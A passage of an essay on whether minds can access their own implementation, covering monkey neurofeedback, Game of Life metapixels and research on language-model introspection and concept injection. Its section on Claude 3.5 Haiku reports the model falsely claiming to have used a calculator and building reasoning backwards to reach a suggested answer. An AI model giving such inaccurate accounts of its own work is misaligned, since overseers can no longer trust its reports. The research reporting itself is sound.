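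Quanta Magazine (2018) describes a later study by the same group, which found that monkeys learning a rule within the manifold reused the activity patterns they already had. One explanation is that they aim differently. If the cursor starts drifting left, a monkey can correct it by intending to move further right. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* (2025) supports this idea. Monkeys in that study saw a target, waited after it disappeared and then moved a cursor to it with their brain activity. As they adapted to the task, their activity before a movement already reflected the adapted command. The monkeys were apparently changing which movement they planned, which is control by content.

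### New patterns and one-way sequences

The limits Sadtler and colleagues found apply to a few hours of practice. *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), by Emily Oby and colleagues, reports that monkeys given several days learned to use some rules outside the manifold, and produced activity patterns that the researchers had not seen before training. In the three-neuron model, this would mean that the connections had changed enough for neurons 1 and 3 to fire differently. The monkey would have changed the plane itself just by continuing to try to move a cursor.

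There are also limits on the order in which patterns occur. In the three-neuron model, suppose that b normally rises before a, so the state travels clockwise around the plane. The monkey can easily reach every point on this path, but it might still be unable to go around it anticlockwise.

Oby and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*. They found sequences of motor-cortex activity that monkeys followed naturally as they moved a cursor between targets, then challenged the monkeys to produce the same states in reverse or along a different path. The monkeys failed, even though, according to Carnegie Mellon University, they could see on the screen what they had to do and would have been rewarded for it. Orsborn (2025) concludes in a commentary on the experiment, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, that these sequences cannot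 change rapidly. Longer training might change them, as it did the patterns in the 2019 experiment.

The sequences may be more flexible in timing than in direction. Yin, Andersen and their colleagues (2025) studied people who moved a cursor with a brain implant. During movements that lasted several seconds, people sustained their motor-cortex activity, in effect pausing the sequence. This may have been possible because people already hold a steady intention when they move slowly or push against something.

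### What the subject selects

In all of these experiments, the subject works toward an outcome using a neuron that the experimenter has chosen. Fetz's monkeys were trying to get food, and Patel's patients were trying to lift a square. If the experimenter moved the electrode or changed the rule, the same effort might no longer affect the screen, and the subject would have to look for a different one that did. The subject cannot tell from her own experience which neuron the electrode is recording, and the display gives her no privileged access to it.

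Trying to control one neuron also changes the activity of many others. Liu and Schieber (2020), in *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, had monkeys move a cursor with just four neurons in the motor cortex, and found task-related activity in several other areas. The four neurons differed from the rest in that the experimenters had connected them to the cursor.

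People who use brain implants for practical purposes also control their neurons through what they think about. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026) describes a paralysed man who types by trying to move his fingers, while a computer decodes 30 different finger movements from his brain activity. With practice he went from 30 or 40 characters a minute to 110. He thought about moving his fingers and what he wanted to type, and he didn't need to know anything about his neurons.

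Patel's patients are harder to classify, because nobody told them what to think about. They may have tried different memories or moods until one worked, or they may have had no strategy they could describe. Patel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who reported no particular strategy did better at neurofeedback than those who reported one. Without such a strategy, a person intends only to raise the square, and some learning process in the brain finds activity that does it. In studies of mice, neurons near the chosen one change their activity at first but stop as the animal improves, which suggests that this process can become quite precise.

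So a brain can learn to activate one neuron fairly selectively, even though the person never picks that neuron out. This is probably best called control by content, with an instrument that picks out the neuron. The content may be as simple as the wish to see a square go up. The control still comes from within, because the recording equipment doesn't make the neuron fire. This also answers the question about neuron Z, which a monkey could not activate by intending to reach left. With the right feedback, an animal can often acquire an intention that reliably activates such a neuron.

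Control by element would require the subject to choose between neurons. *Tuning pathological brain oscillations with neurofeedback* proposes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Epilepsy patients who already have a grid of 64 electrodes on the brain would try to activate whichever electrode the experimenter named. Guessing would be right one time in 64. Each electrode picks up activity from many neurons, but researchers could run the same test with single cells.

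A patient might pass such a test even if her brain had only ten patterns of activity available, because different mixtures of those patterns can make many different neurons the most active in turn. Activating one neuron without changing the other 63 would be much harder, since most mixtures change many neurons at once. She would also have to learn from the display which effort activated which neuron, as an infant learns which kick moves the mobile.

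## A mind made of patterns in the Game of Life

Nobody fully understands how neurons work, so an unknown pathway might always explain why a monkey or a patient succeeded. The Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, has no hidden mechanisms because one short rule determines everything that happens. If a mind existed as a pattern on this grid, we could work out exactly what it could read and change at its own lowest level.

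### The rule and the glider

The grid is endless and made of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. All the cells update together, one step at a time. If exactly three of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. Someone chooses which cells are on at the start, and the rule determines every later step.

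The simplest moving pattern is the glider, which has five cells on. Here # marks a cell that is on:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom-left cell go off because each has only one neighbour on. Two empty cells come on because each has exactly three neighbours on. Each later step also turns two cells off and two on. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right, although no cell has moved.

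Other patterns can serve as the parts of a computer. A "gun" emits a steady stream of gliders, and an "eater" destroys a glider that hits it and then repairs itself. A glider that arrives at a certain place and time can stand for 1, and its absence for 0. If a gun's stream crosses an input path at an angle where two gliders destroy each other, the gun's glider gets through only when no input glider arrives, so the output is the opposite of the input. With enough crossings of this kind, a builder can make a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing one would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre per cell.

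### Gliders as real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defends talking about gliders, even though the rule for cells already predicts everything on the grid. By his test, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list of their elements, even if nobody has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the alternation takes far fewer, even with a few misprinted dots listed as exceptions.

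The glider passes this test. If a region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells is empty except for one glider, listing the cells takes a million bits. The glider's position takes about 20 bits, and four more specify which of its 16 possible shapes and orientations it has. We can also predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along in each direction, without computing 400 million cell updates. The prediction fails if debris hits the glider, but Dennett accepts this kind of risk in exchange for a shorter description.

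Dennett's most ambitious example is a Life computer playing chess against itself. Someone who has worked out which cells represent which pieces can predict how the pattern will change by finding White's best move, instead of updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Dennett suggests that beliefs are real in much the same way, as patterns that let us predict what people will do.

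He also accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same data and both predict successfully. This raises the worry that an ingenious interpreter could find a mind in any busy part of the grid. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion that requires a short program to be able to carry out the interpretation. This would exclude an interpretation that needed an enormous table of special cases, since most of the supposed mind would then be in the table.

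Dennett remarks that nothing in the Life world is hidden from view. This is true for someone watching the screen, but a pattern on the grid can receive information only from cells that affect it.

### What a glider can register

We can state exactly how much information that is for a glider. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer (2014) counts the off cells next to a glider's on cells as part of the glider, because it can't reach its next shape unless those cells are off. Another 24 cells surround the glider under this definition, and they can be on or off in 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations. Beer tried every combination on the glider's two basic shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket.

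The glider survives in at least one of its shapes in only 93,788 of these surroundings, or about 0.6%. The wedge survives in 72,440 of them and the rocket in 22,496. When Beer let the wedge's 72,440 surroundings evolve on an otherwise empty grid, only 4,458 left it intact after a second step, and 2,241 after more than ten.

In Beer's sense, a glider registers a difference in its surroundings if the difference leaves it in a different state. An outside observer can sort the survivable surroundings into six classes by how they turn, flip or reshape the glider. But a glider cannot determine which way it faces or whether it is a mirror image, so from its own position there are only four classes. At each step, a surviving glider becomes either a wedge or a rocket, so surroundings that take 24 bits to describe leave at most one bit in the glider. Empty space and 8,319 of the other surroundings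 that a wedge survives all have the same effect on it.

Beer takes the term "cognitive domain" from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used it for all the interactions a living thing can undergo without losing its identity. He concedes that the term is controversial. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that a system which merely survives or disintegrates has no sense of better or worse. Beer replies that survivable surroundings leave a glider in different states, which affect what it can survive next, and he regards this as an implicit valuation. That seems to credit the glider with too much. It certainly has no access to its implementation as defined earlier, because it has no thoughts or reports in which to use information about its implementation.

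A larger pattern could learn more than a glider can, because it could shelter behind eaters, send out expendable gliders and record which ones came back. But like a glider, it could learn of a change in a cell only if that change affected its own state without destroying the pattern.

### What a Life mind could change

Suppose that an enormous pattern of this kind is a mind. Its thinking consists of cells turning on and off, so it changes cells whenever it thinks. It might also be able to set a particular cell. People who build Life patterns make stable objects by colliding gliders at chosen places, and a mind equipped with glider guns could do the same, even inside its own memory. It would need to know where to aim the gliders, and it could easily damage itself.

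The mind could never change the update rule, which is the inviolate level in Hofstadter's sense. A cell with exactly three live neighbours would still be live at the next step, whatever the mind built.

### Life inside Life

The grid a mind runs on could itself be a pattern on another grid. Between 2005 and 2006, Brice Due built the OTCA metapixel, a Life pattern that behaves like a single Life cell. Copies placed side by side form an upper grid in which each copy is one cell. According to LifeWiki's *OTCA metapixel*, each metapixel measures 2,048 by 2,048 cells and takes 35,328 steps to update once.

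Ghassaei (2020) explains how the metapixel works. A clock inside it releases gliders at fixed times. These set off a train of nine spaceships (moving patterns, like gliders) that travels around the edge and loses one ship for each neighbouring metapixel that is on, so the number of missing ships gives the neighbour count. The count selects a slot in each of two columns, one for cells that are off and one for cells that are on. Three eaters in these columns encode the rule of Life. One turns an off cell on when it has three live neighbours, and the other two keep an on cell on when it has two or three. Finally, the metapixel switches its display, an area that fills with spaceships when the metapixel is on.

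One update of one upper cell therefore requires

2,048 × 2,048 × 35,328 = 148,176,371,712,

or about 1.5 × 10¹¹, updates of lower cells. A glider made of metapixels takes four upper updates, or 141,312 lower steps, to move 2,048 lower cells diagonally. That is one cell every 69 steps, whereas an ordinary glider moves one cell every four.

People have built a working Tetris game on such grids, as described in Hackaday's *Building a Working Game of Tetris in Conway's Game of Life* (2017). In 2016 Adam Goucher presented a blinker made of metapixels that were themselves made of metapixels. A blinker is a line of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, and each flip of this one takes about 1.25 billion steps on the lowest-level grid. Each top-level cell needs about 2.2 × 10²² cell updates.

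Inhabitants of an upper grid could discover the rule of Life if they could observe single upper cells. A cell and its eight neighbours have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of states, so scientists would only have to see which state the cell took after each combination. They would soon notice that only the cell's own state and the number of live neighbours matter, which leaves 18 cases.

The inhabitants could not discover the lower grid if every metapixel worked perfectly. If an ordinary Life grid started with the same pattern as the upper grid, the two would match at every update, because a metapixel always reaches the same next state as an ordinary cell would. The inhabitants' instruments, memories and conclusions are patterns in the grid, so they would match too. Any apparent evidence of metapixels found on the upper grid would also be found on the ordinary grid, which has no metapixels,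 so it could not show that metapixels exist.

The inhabitants of the upper grid could not detect its slowness, because everything they could use as a clock would be slowed by the same factor. G4G Gift Exchange Archive's *Conway's Game of Life* similarly notes that if a laboratory doubles the speed at which it runs Life, gliders cross the screen twice as fast but nothing changes within the Life universe.

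A mind on the grid could not detect the design of the lower level either. The metapixel in LifeWiki's *p1 megacell* measures 32,768 by 32,768 cells and has a period of 16,777,216 steps, so it needs about 120,000 times as many cell updates as Due's to do the same job. Another design, described in LifeWiki's *Unit cell*, takes itself apart when it switches off, and its neighbours rebuild it when it should switch on. A mind on that grid would constantly lose and regain parts of its hardware, with no effect on its thoughts.

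### How the lower grid could show itself

A fault could reveal the lower grid, for example if a stray glider drifted in from beyond the edge of the metapixels. Each metapixel records a live neighbour with what Life Lexicon's *Honey bit* describes as a one-bit memory. An incoming glider hits a stable pattern called a beehive and converts it into two other stable patterns, and a passing spaceship later tests for the change. If the stray glider hit a beehive in the right way, the metapixel would count one neighbour too many. An upper cell that was off and had only two neighbours on would then turn on, against the rule. The test also restores the beehive, so the next count could be correct, and the inhabitants would have seen a single inexplicable event.

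Damage to the columns that encode the rule would last longer. If debris destroyed the eater that keeps a cell on when it has two live neighbours, that upper cell would from then on turn off whenever it had two. A law of the upper grid is a state of the lower one, so a glider in the lower grid could change a law that the inhabitants have no way to change.

Many collisions would probably upset a metapixel's timing and scatter wreckage into its neighbours. Each upper cell depends only on its immediate neighbours, so influence on the upper grid can travel at most one cell per update. During one upper update, a lower glider with a clear path covers 8,832 lower cells diagonally, which is more than four metapixels. These collisions could therefore be especially informative, because inhabitants who saw a disturbance jump several cells in one update would know that something other than their rule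 was carrying it.

A single anomaly would be weak evidence for metapixels, because the world might have a rule with rare exceptions. The inhabitants would need to observe many faults and have a theory that predicted their form, for example that most miscounts are off by one. They would also have to survive the faults. An error in the cells that made up their own memory might alter their record of the event, so they would do better to study distant errors.

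### Virtual machines and their hardware

Steinhart, a philosopher, treats the cells of Life as hardware and its gliders as software. Ordinary computers have similar layers. A virtual machine is a machine that exists as a running program, such as an operating system or a chess program. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley argued in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003) that minds are virtual machines running on brains. On their account, a machine that monitored and classified its own states could develop concepts of them that it could not fully explain to anyone else. It might then describe those states much as philosophers describe qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) use Dennett's list, on which qualia are supposed to be intrinsic, ineffable, private and immediate.

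A running virtual machine has real effects on hardware. When a chess program selects a bishop move, voltages change in the memory and the screen, and they would have changed differently if it had selected a knight move. *Evolution the Computer Systems Engineer Designing Minds*, one of Sloman's later papers, holds that we cannot specify such causal connections without concepts that physics cannot define. "Checkmate" would be an example. Sloman thinks this, together with self-monitoring inside the virtual machine, explains some of what makes consciousness seem irreducible.

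The self-monitoring need not extend to the hardware. An operating system can list the programs it is running and the memory each one uses without representing any transistors. *How Virtual Machinery Can Bridge the Explanatory Gap*, a talk by Sloman, suggests that evolution and engineers both arrived at self-monitoring virtual machines because increasingly abstract mechanisms helped to solve increasingly complex control problems. If so, a mind's ignorance of its neurons could be a side effect of good design, since a monitor that tracked every neuron would be a poor guide to what to do next. This history is plausible, but Sloman's argument doesn't establish that the brain's self-monitoring stops short of its neurons.

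Real virtual machines are also less isolated than a perfect upper grid, because they often have a clock that does not slow down when they do. A program can time how long it takes to fetch a number. A quick result suggests that the hardware had kept a copy in the small, fast memory near the processor, which is information that the program's own instructions do not contain. A program on an emulated computer may similarly detect that some operations take unusually long, which hints at the emulation.

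Software can even alter hardware states that it has no permission to write to. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips could flip bits in neighboring rows because the electrical disturbance leaks across, an effect called Rowhammer. Bits can also flip when a cosmic ray strikes a chip, which is the closest equivalent in a computer to a stray glider. Error-correcting memory repairs most of these flips before any program can read them, so a mind could find out less about its hardware as engineers made that hardware more reliable.

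### What a designer would have to add

A designer could let a mind in the upper grid read the lower grid by building a special metapixel that sends a spaceship to a chosen lower location and turns on if the spaceship hits something. Another special metapixel could let the mind write by releasing a lower-grid glider towards that location whenever the mind switched it on. The reading metapixel would have to break the rule of Life in the upper grid, since its state would depend on something besides itself and its eight neighbours. The designer has to make such exceptions because even a cleverer mind could not find a channel like this in an upper grid that always follows the rule.

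A metapixel covers 2²² lower cells, so just 22 upper cells could store the address of any one of them. Another 16 could specify one of the 35,328 lower steps within an update, and one more could store that cell's state at that step. A full record of one metapixel at one moment would take more than four million upper cells, each of them another metapixel, so the mind could only take samples. It would also have to restore any 1 it read from a honey bit, because the spaceship that detects a stored 1 erases it, and the next neighbour count would otherwise be wrong.

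Alternatively, the designer could write the metapixel's blueprint somewhere on the upper grid before starting it. Inhabitants who read it could calculate which lower cells were on at every step, because a faultless metapixel always responds to the same situation in the same way. They would then have true and very detailed beliefs about their own implementation. But if the same text appeared on an ordinary Life grid, the inhabitants there would believe it too and be wrong, and neither group could test it. The blueprint also would not give the upper inhabitants a new way to change lower cells. They could still change them only by changing upper cells, and each such change would alter a great many lower cells at once.

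### Whether a pattern could be a mind

All this assumes that a Life pattern could be a mind, which many people would deny. Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* (2018), a critical piece, describes a common argument that it could. The argument is that Life can do whatever a universal Turing machine can, which includes whatever a conventional computer can do, and that anything that passes the Turing test, by conversing as a person would, has cognitive states. So if a conventional computer can pass the test, a Life pattern could have cognitive states.

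The premise about the Turing test is the doubtful one. Because the Game of Life is universal, some pattern in it could produce the same conversation as a given computer, but this does not show that producing the conversation requires thought or experience. The same doubt applies to a simulated brain, and nothing about the Game of Life resolves it.

The limits on access are the same whether or not Life patterns can have experiences, because they follow from which states can affect which others. If Life patterns can have experiences, those experiences might depend on what implements the grid, and a mind made of metapixels might feel different from its counterpart on an ordinary grid. But the two would have the same memories and make the same reports, so neither could ever report the difference.

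## Language models reporting on their own computation

A language model, like a pattern in the Game of Life, runs in simple, exact steps that researchers can record completely. It is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. Researchers can therefore ask a model how it reached an answer and compare its reply with the recorded activations.

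### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to represent the model's activations as "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. Then they worked out which features strengthened or weakened which others. To see what the arithmetic features responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

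Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for adding such a pair, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would have given the same answer.

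The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a list of citations, it was active just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which the model can find by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helps produce the answer.

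When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no sign of carrying, and the rough estimate takes the place of a carry. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they may have missed something. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding.

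Other models also add in ways that aren't taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. Its winding works like a dial. If the dial has ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. The dial gives the last digit of the sum, and the distance along the helix can give its size.

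### Hofstadter's forecast about adding

Hofstadter predicted that a thinking computer would have no access to the level where it adds numbers. If a language model counts as a thinking program, he was right. Its processors add numbers quickly and exactly, but the model cannot directly use them to add 36 and 59. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion learned numbers, or parameters, and uses nearly all of them in one multiplication and one addition for each token it produces. Producing the token "95" therefore takes about 810 billion operations, while a calculator needs only one addition to get the same answer.

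His suggestion that rich concepts of numbers might make the program add as slowly as people do was less accurate. Haiku's features for adding are active in many settings, including tables of astronomical observations, but the model processes them in parallel and produces an answer in a fraction of a second.

Longer sums are harder to do in one go. The sum of 444,444 and 555,555 begins with a 9, but if either number were larger by one, the sum would be 1,000,000. A model writes its answer from left to right, so without any written working it has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. It can avoid this by writing out the steps or by sending the sum to a calculator program, as many models now do and as Hofstadter had already allowed.

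### True and false explanations

Haiku sometimes describes its own computation accurately. When asked for floor(5 × √0.64), the square root of 0.64 multiplied by 5 and rounded down, it wrote that the root was 0.8 and gave the answer 4. Its activations showed that it had computed the square root of 64. It still computed the root correctly when the question suggested a different final answer.

But Haiku may not have needed to inspect its activations to give this account. It wrote the steps before the answer and computed each step from text that included the earlier ones. Someone who does long division on paper can likewise report the steps by looking at the page.

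The researchers also replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku could not readily compute. In one case, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. In another, the researchers suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and gave that as the cosine. The actual value is about 0.76. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku produced working that led to those.

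People also give sincere but invented explanations, which psychologists call confabulations. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the rightmost and only 12% the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

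Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often know what they have decided but not how they decided it, and that they explain the decision with a plausible theory instead. As evidence, they noted that people who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as its participants. Such explanations involve no privileged access. Neither does Haiku's remark about carrying the 1, which anyone who had learned addition at school could have made without knowing anything about Haiku.

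### Injecting a concept

A model that gives a false account of how it does addition may still have some access to its activations. To test a model's report about its activations, a researcher needs to know what they represent. One way to know is to add a representation of a chosen concept to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method, called concept injection, on nine Claude models.

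Lindsey first recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. Suppose that a layer had only three activations, which were (5, 2, 7) for bread and (4, 2, 3) on average. The difference, (1, 0, 4), would be the bread vector. To inject it, Lindsey added a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model was processing something else:

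new activations = old activations + α × concept vector.

The number α is the strength of the injection. In the example, a strength of 2 means adding (2, 0, 8). Meanwhile, the researchers gave the model a prompt that did not mention bread. In it, they explained that they could inject thoughts into the model's network, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. It must have an internal source, so the model cannot simply have inferred its state from what it had already written. It must also come from a metacognitive representation, which represents the state as the model's own. Suppose a researcher injected "love" and asked the model what it was thinking about. The model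 might write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because the injection had made that word likely. The report would be true, but the model need not have registered that it had such a thought. Asking whether the model detects an injected thought is a better test because the word "love" doesn't answer that question. Lindsey says that passing this test is still only indirect evidence of metacognition.

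Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the model). A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

The models failed about four times out of five. They usually missed weak injections. In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", Opus 4.1 answered that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it began to say that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters" and only then reported something odd, apparently because it had read the evidence in its own output. It also described how successful injections felt, but the experiment provides no way to check those descriptions.

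Lindsey checked whether injections simply make a model more likely to answer yes. They did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Opus 4.1 also succeeded about as often, in 18% of 50 trials, when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This prompt let it mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection. However, it did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

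Another experiment tested whether models use such information when they aren't asked about injected thoughts. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the record of a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the bread vector into the model's activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model apparently judged whether it had meant to write the word by checking its earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered.

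Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the injections on Claude, including the newer models released since, because they cannot alter its activations. They have mostly used open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can still ask newer closed models to predict their own behaviour. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) did this in *Me, Myself, and π*, using tasks such as naming a particular word of an answer before writing the answer. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. GPT-5.2 could also partly predict, without writing out any reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. But a model might do this without using any information about its activations, by starting to work on the dilemma, just as a person can predict her own choice by imagining the situation.

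### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something has changed in their activations without being able to tell what. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. In 30 trials without an injection, it reported none.

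Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these guesses (74.8%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If a model could partly read the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept, as "cake" is to "bread". Instead, both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words.

Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not have recognised it. In most of these experiments, the injection continues while the model writes its answer, which makes it more likely to write the injected word whether or not it has recognised anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting before the answer began, Qwen named the concept much less often. They conclude that the models can detect anomalies but confabulate the content, and compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

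The models' detection of injections was unreliable. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this was less of a problem, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed injections more often than this, so part of the effect seems specific to the question about injections, but an injection can evidently also make a model agree to nonsense.

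In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that information about an injected concept reaches a model's reports. They injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped before the model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, answered. The model detected 0.3% of injections at first. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

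With the document, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. That is about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to produce its name. Their objection is fair, because the injection could still affect later activations even though it was turned off before the model answered.

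Models also seem to have information they fail to report. Researchers can estimate what a model would answer if it stopped at a middle layer. Although the model usually answered no, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection in its middle layers, and these signs weakened towards the final layers. If a model cannot use this information in its answers or reasoning, then the machine contains information that the model cannot access.

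### Prompts that models mistake for injections

Detecting an unusual state is also different from detecting that somebody has changed the activations. In Lindsey's trials, an injected model was always in an unusual state and an uninjected one was not, so a model could have succeeded by detecting either the state or the change. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding trials without injection, in which a strange prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

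Results varied among the open models. When the only choices were an injection or nothing unusual, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected many real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also often classified the strange prompts as injections. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result in this version too, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

The researchers then added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection". Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma also failed to distinguish the kinds of trial.

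The version with two choices is a little unfair, because a prompt about an obsession presumably changes a model's activations, and the model had no way to report the real cause. Failure on the version with three choices is harder to excuse, because the model could read the strange instruction in the text. Singh and colleagues conclude only that Lindsey's test cannot establish introspection, not that the models lack it. They note that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of its activations passed a threshold. Such a program would detect injections reliably without any concept of its own states.

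Whether this counts as introspection depends partly on how much we want the word to imply. The threshold program would have a very small amount of access to its implementation, because it would obtain a fact about its activations and use it in a report. But it could not determine which activations had changed, or why.

### How models detect injections

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce its reports. They worked mainly with Gemma3-27B and found a two-stage circuit. Features they call gates normally push the model towards answering no. After an injection, very many features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to changes in different directions. Together they suppress the gates, which lets the model answer yes.

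To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the gates to their normal activity, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead set the gates to their post-injection activity without injecting anything, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name a concept, which relied mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detecting and identifying are separate.

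The study also gives evidence that the model responds to more than movement in a single "yes" direction. Macar and colleagues took pairs of readily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, then injected the same difference in reverse. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. If injections only pushed the model towards yes, reversing one should make a yes answer less likely.

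Models become able to tell injections from ordinary trials during preference training, in which they learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Before its later training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, which was not about injections. Macar and colleagues also found that models can detect injections better than they normally do. Weakening Gemma's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection considerably but caused some extra false alarms. Adding a single trained vector raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without extra false alarms.

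In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether smaller models could also tell where a change had occurred. They changed the activations at one of ten tokens, kept the text the same, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the models could not use their own earlier output as a clue.

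| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The researchers selected concepts that the models located well, so these figures are higher than they would be for concepts in general. Injecting random vectors of the same size did not produce these results, and neither did putting the concept's name in the text without an injection. The models therefore had some information that was not in the text. One group of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, affected whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named.

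Reporting an anomaly's position shows finer access than reporting only that something is wrong, but each position has thousands of activations, and the models did not identify any of them. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not just translate it directly into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states, which a circuit for reporting positions does not clearly provide.

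Locating a change may also be fairly easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and trained a simple external classifier to identify which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model performed at chance, 11.1%. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time when the researchers made a strong change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made the same change at the seventh.

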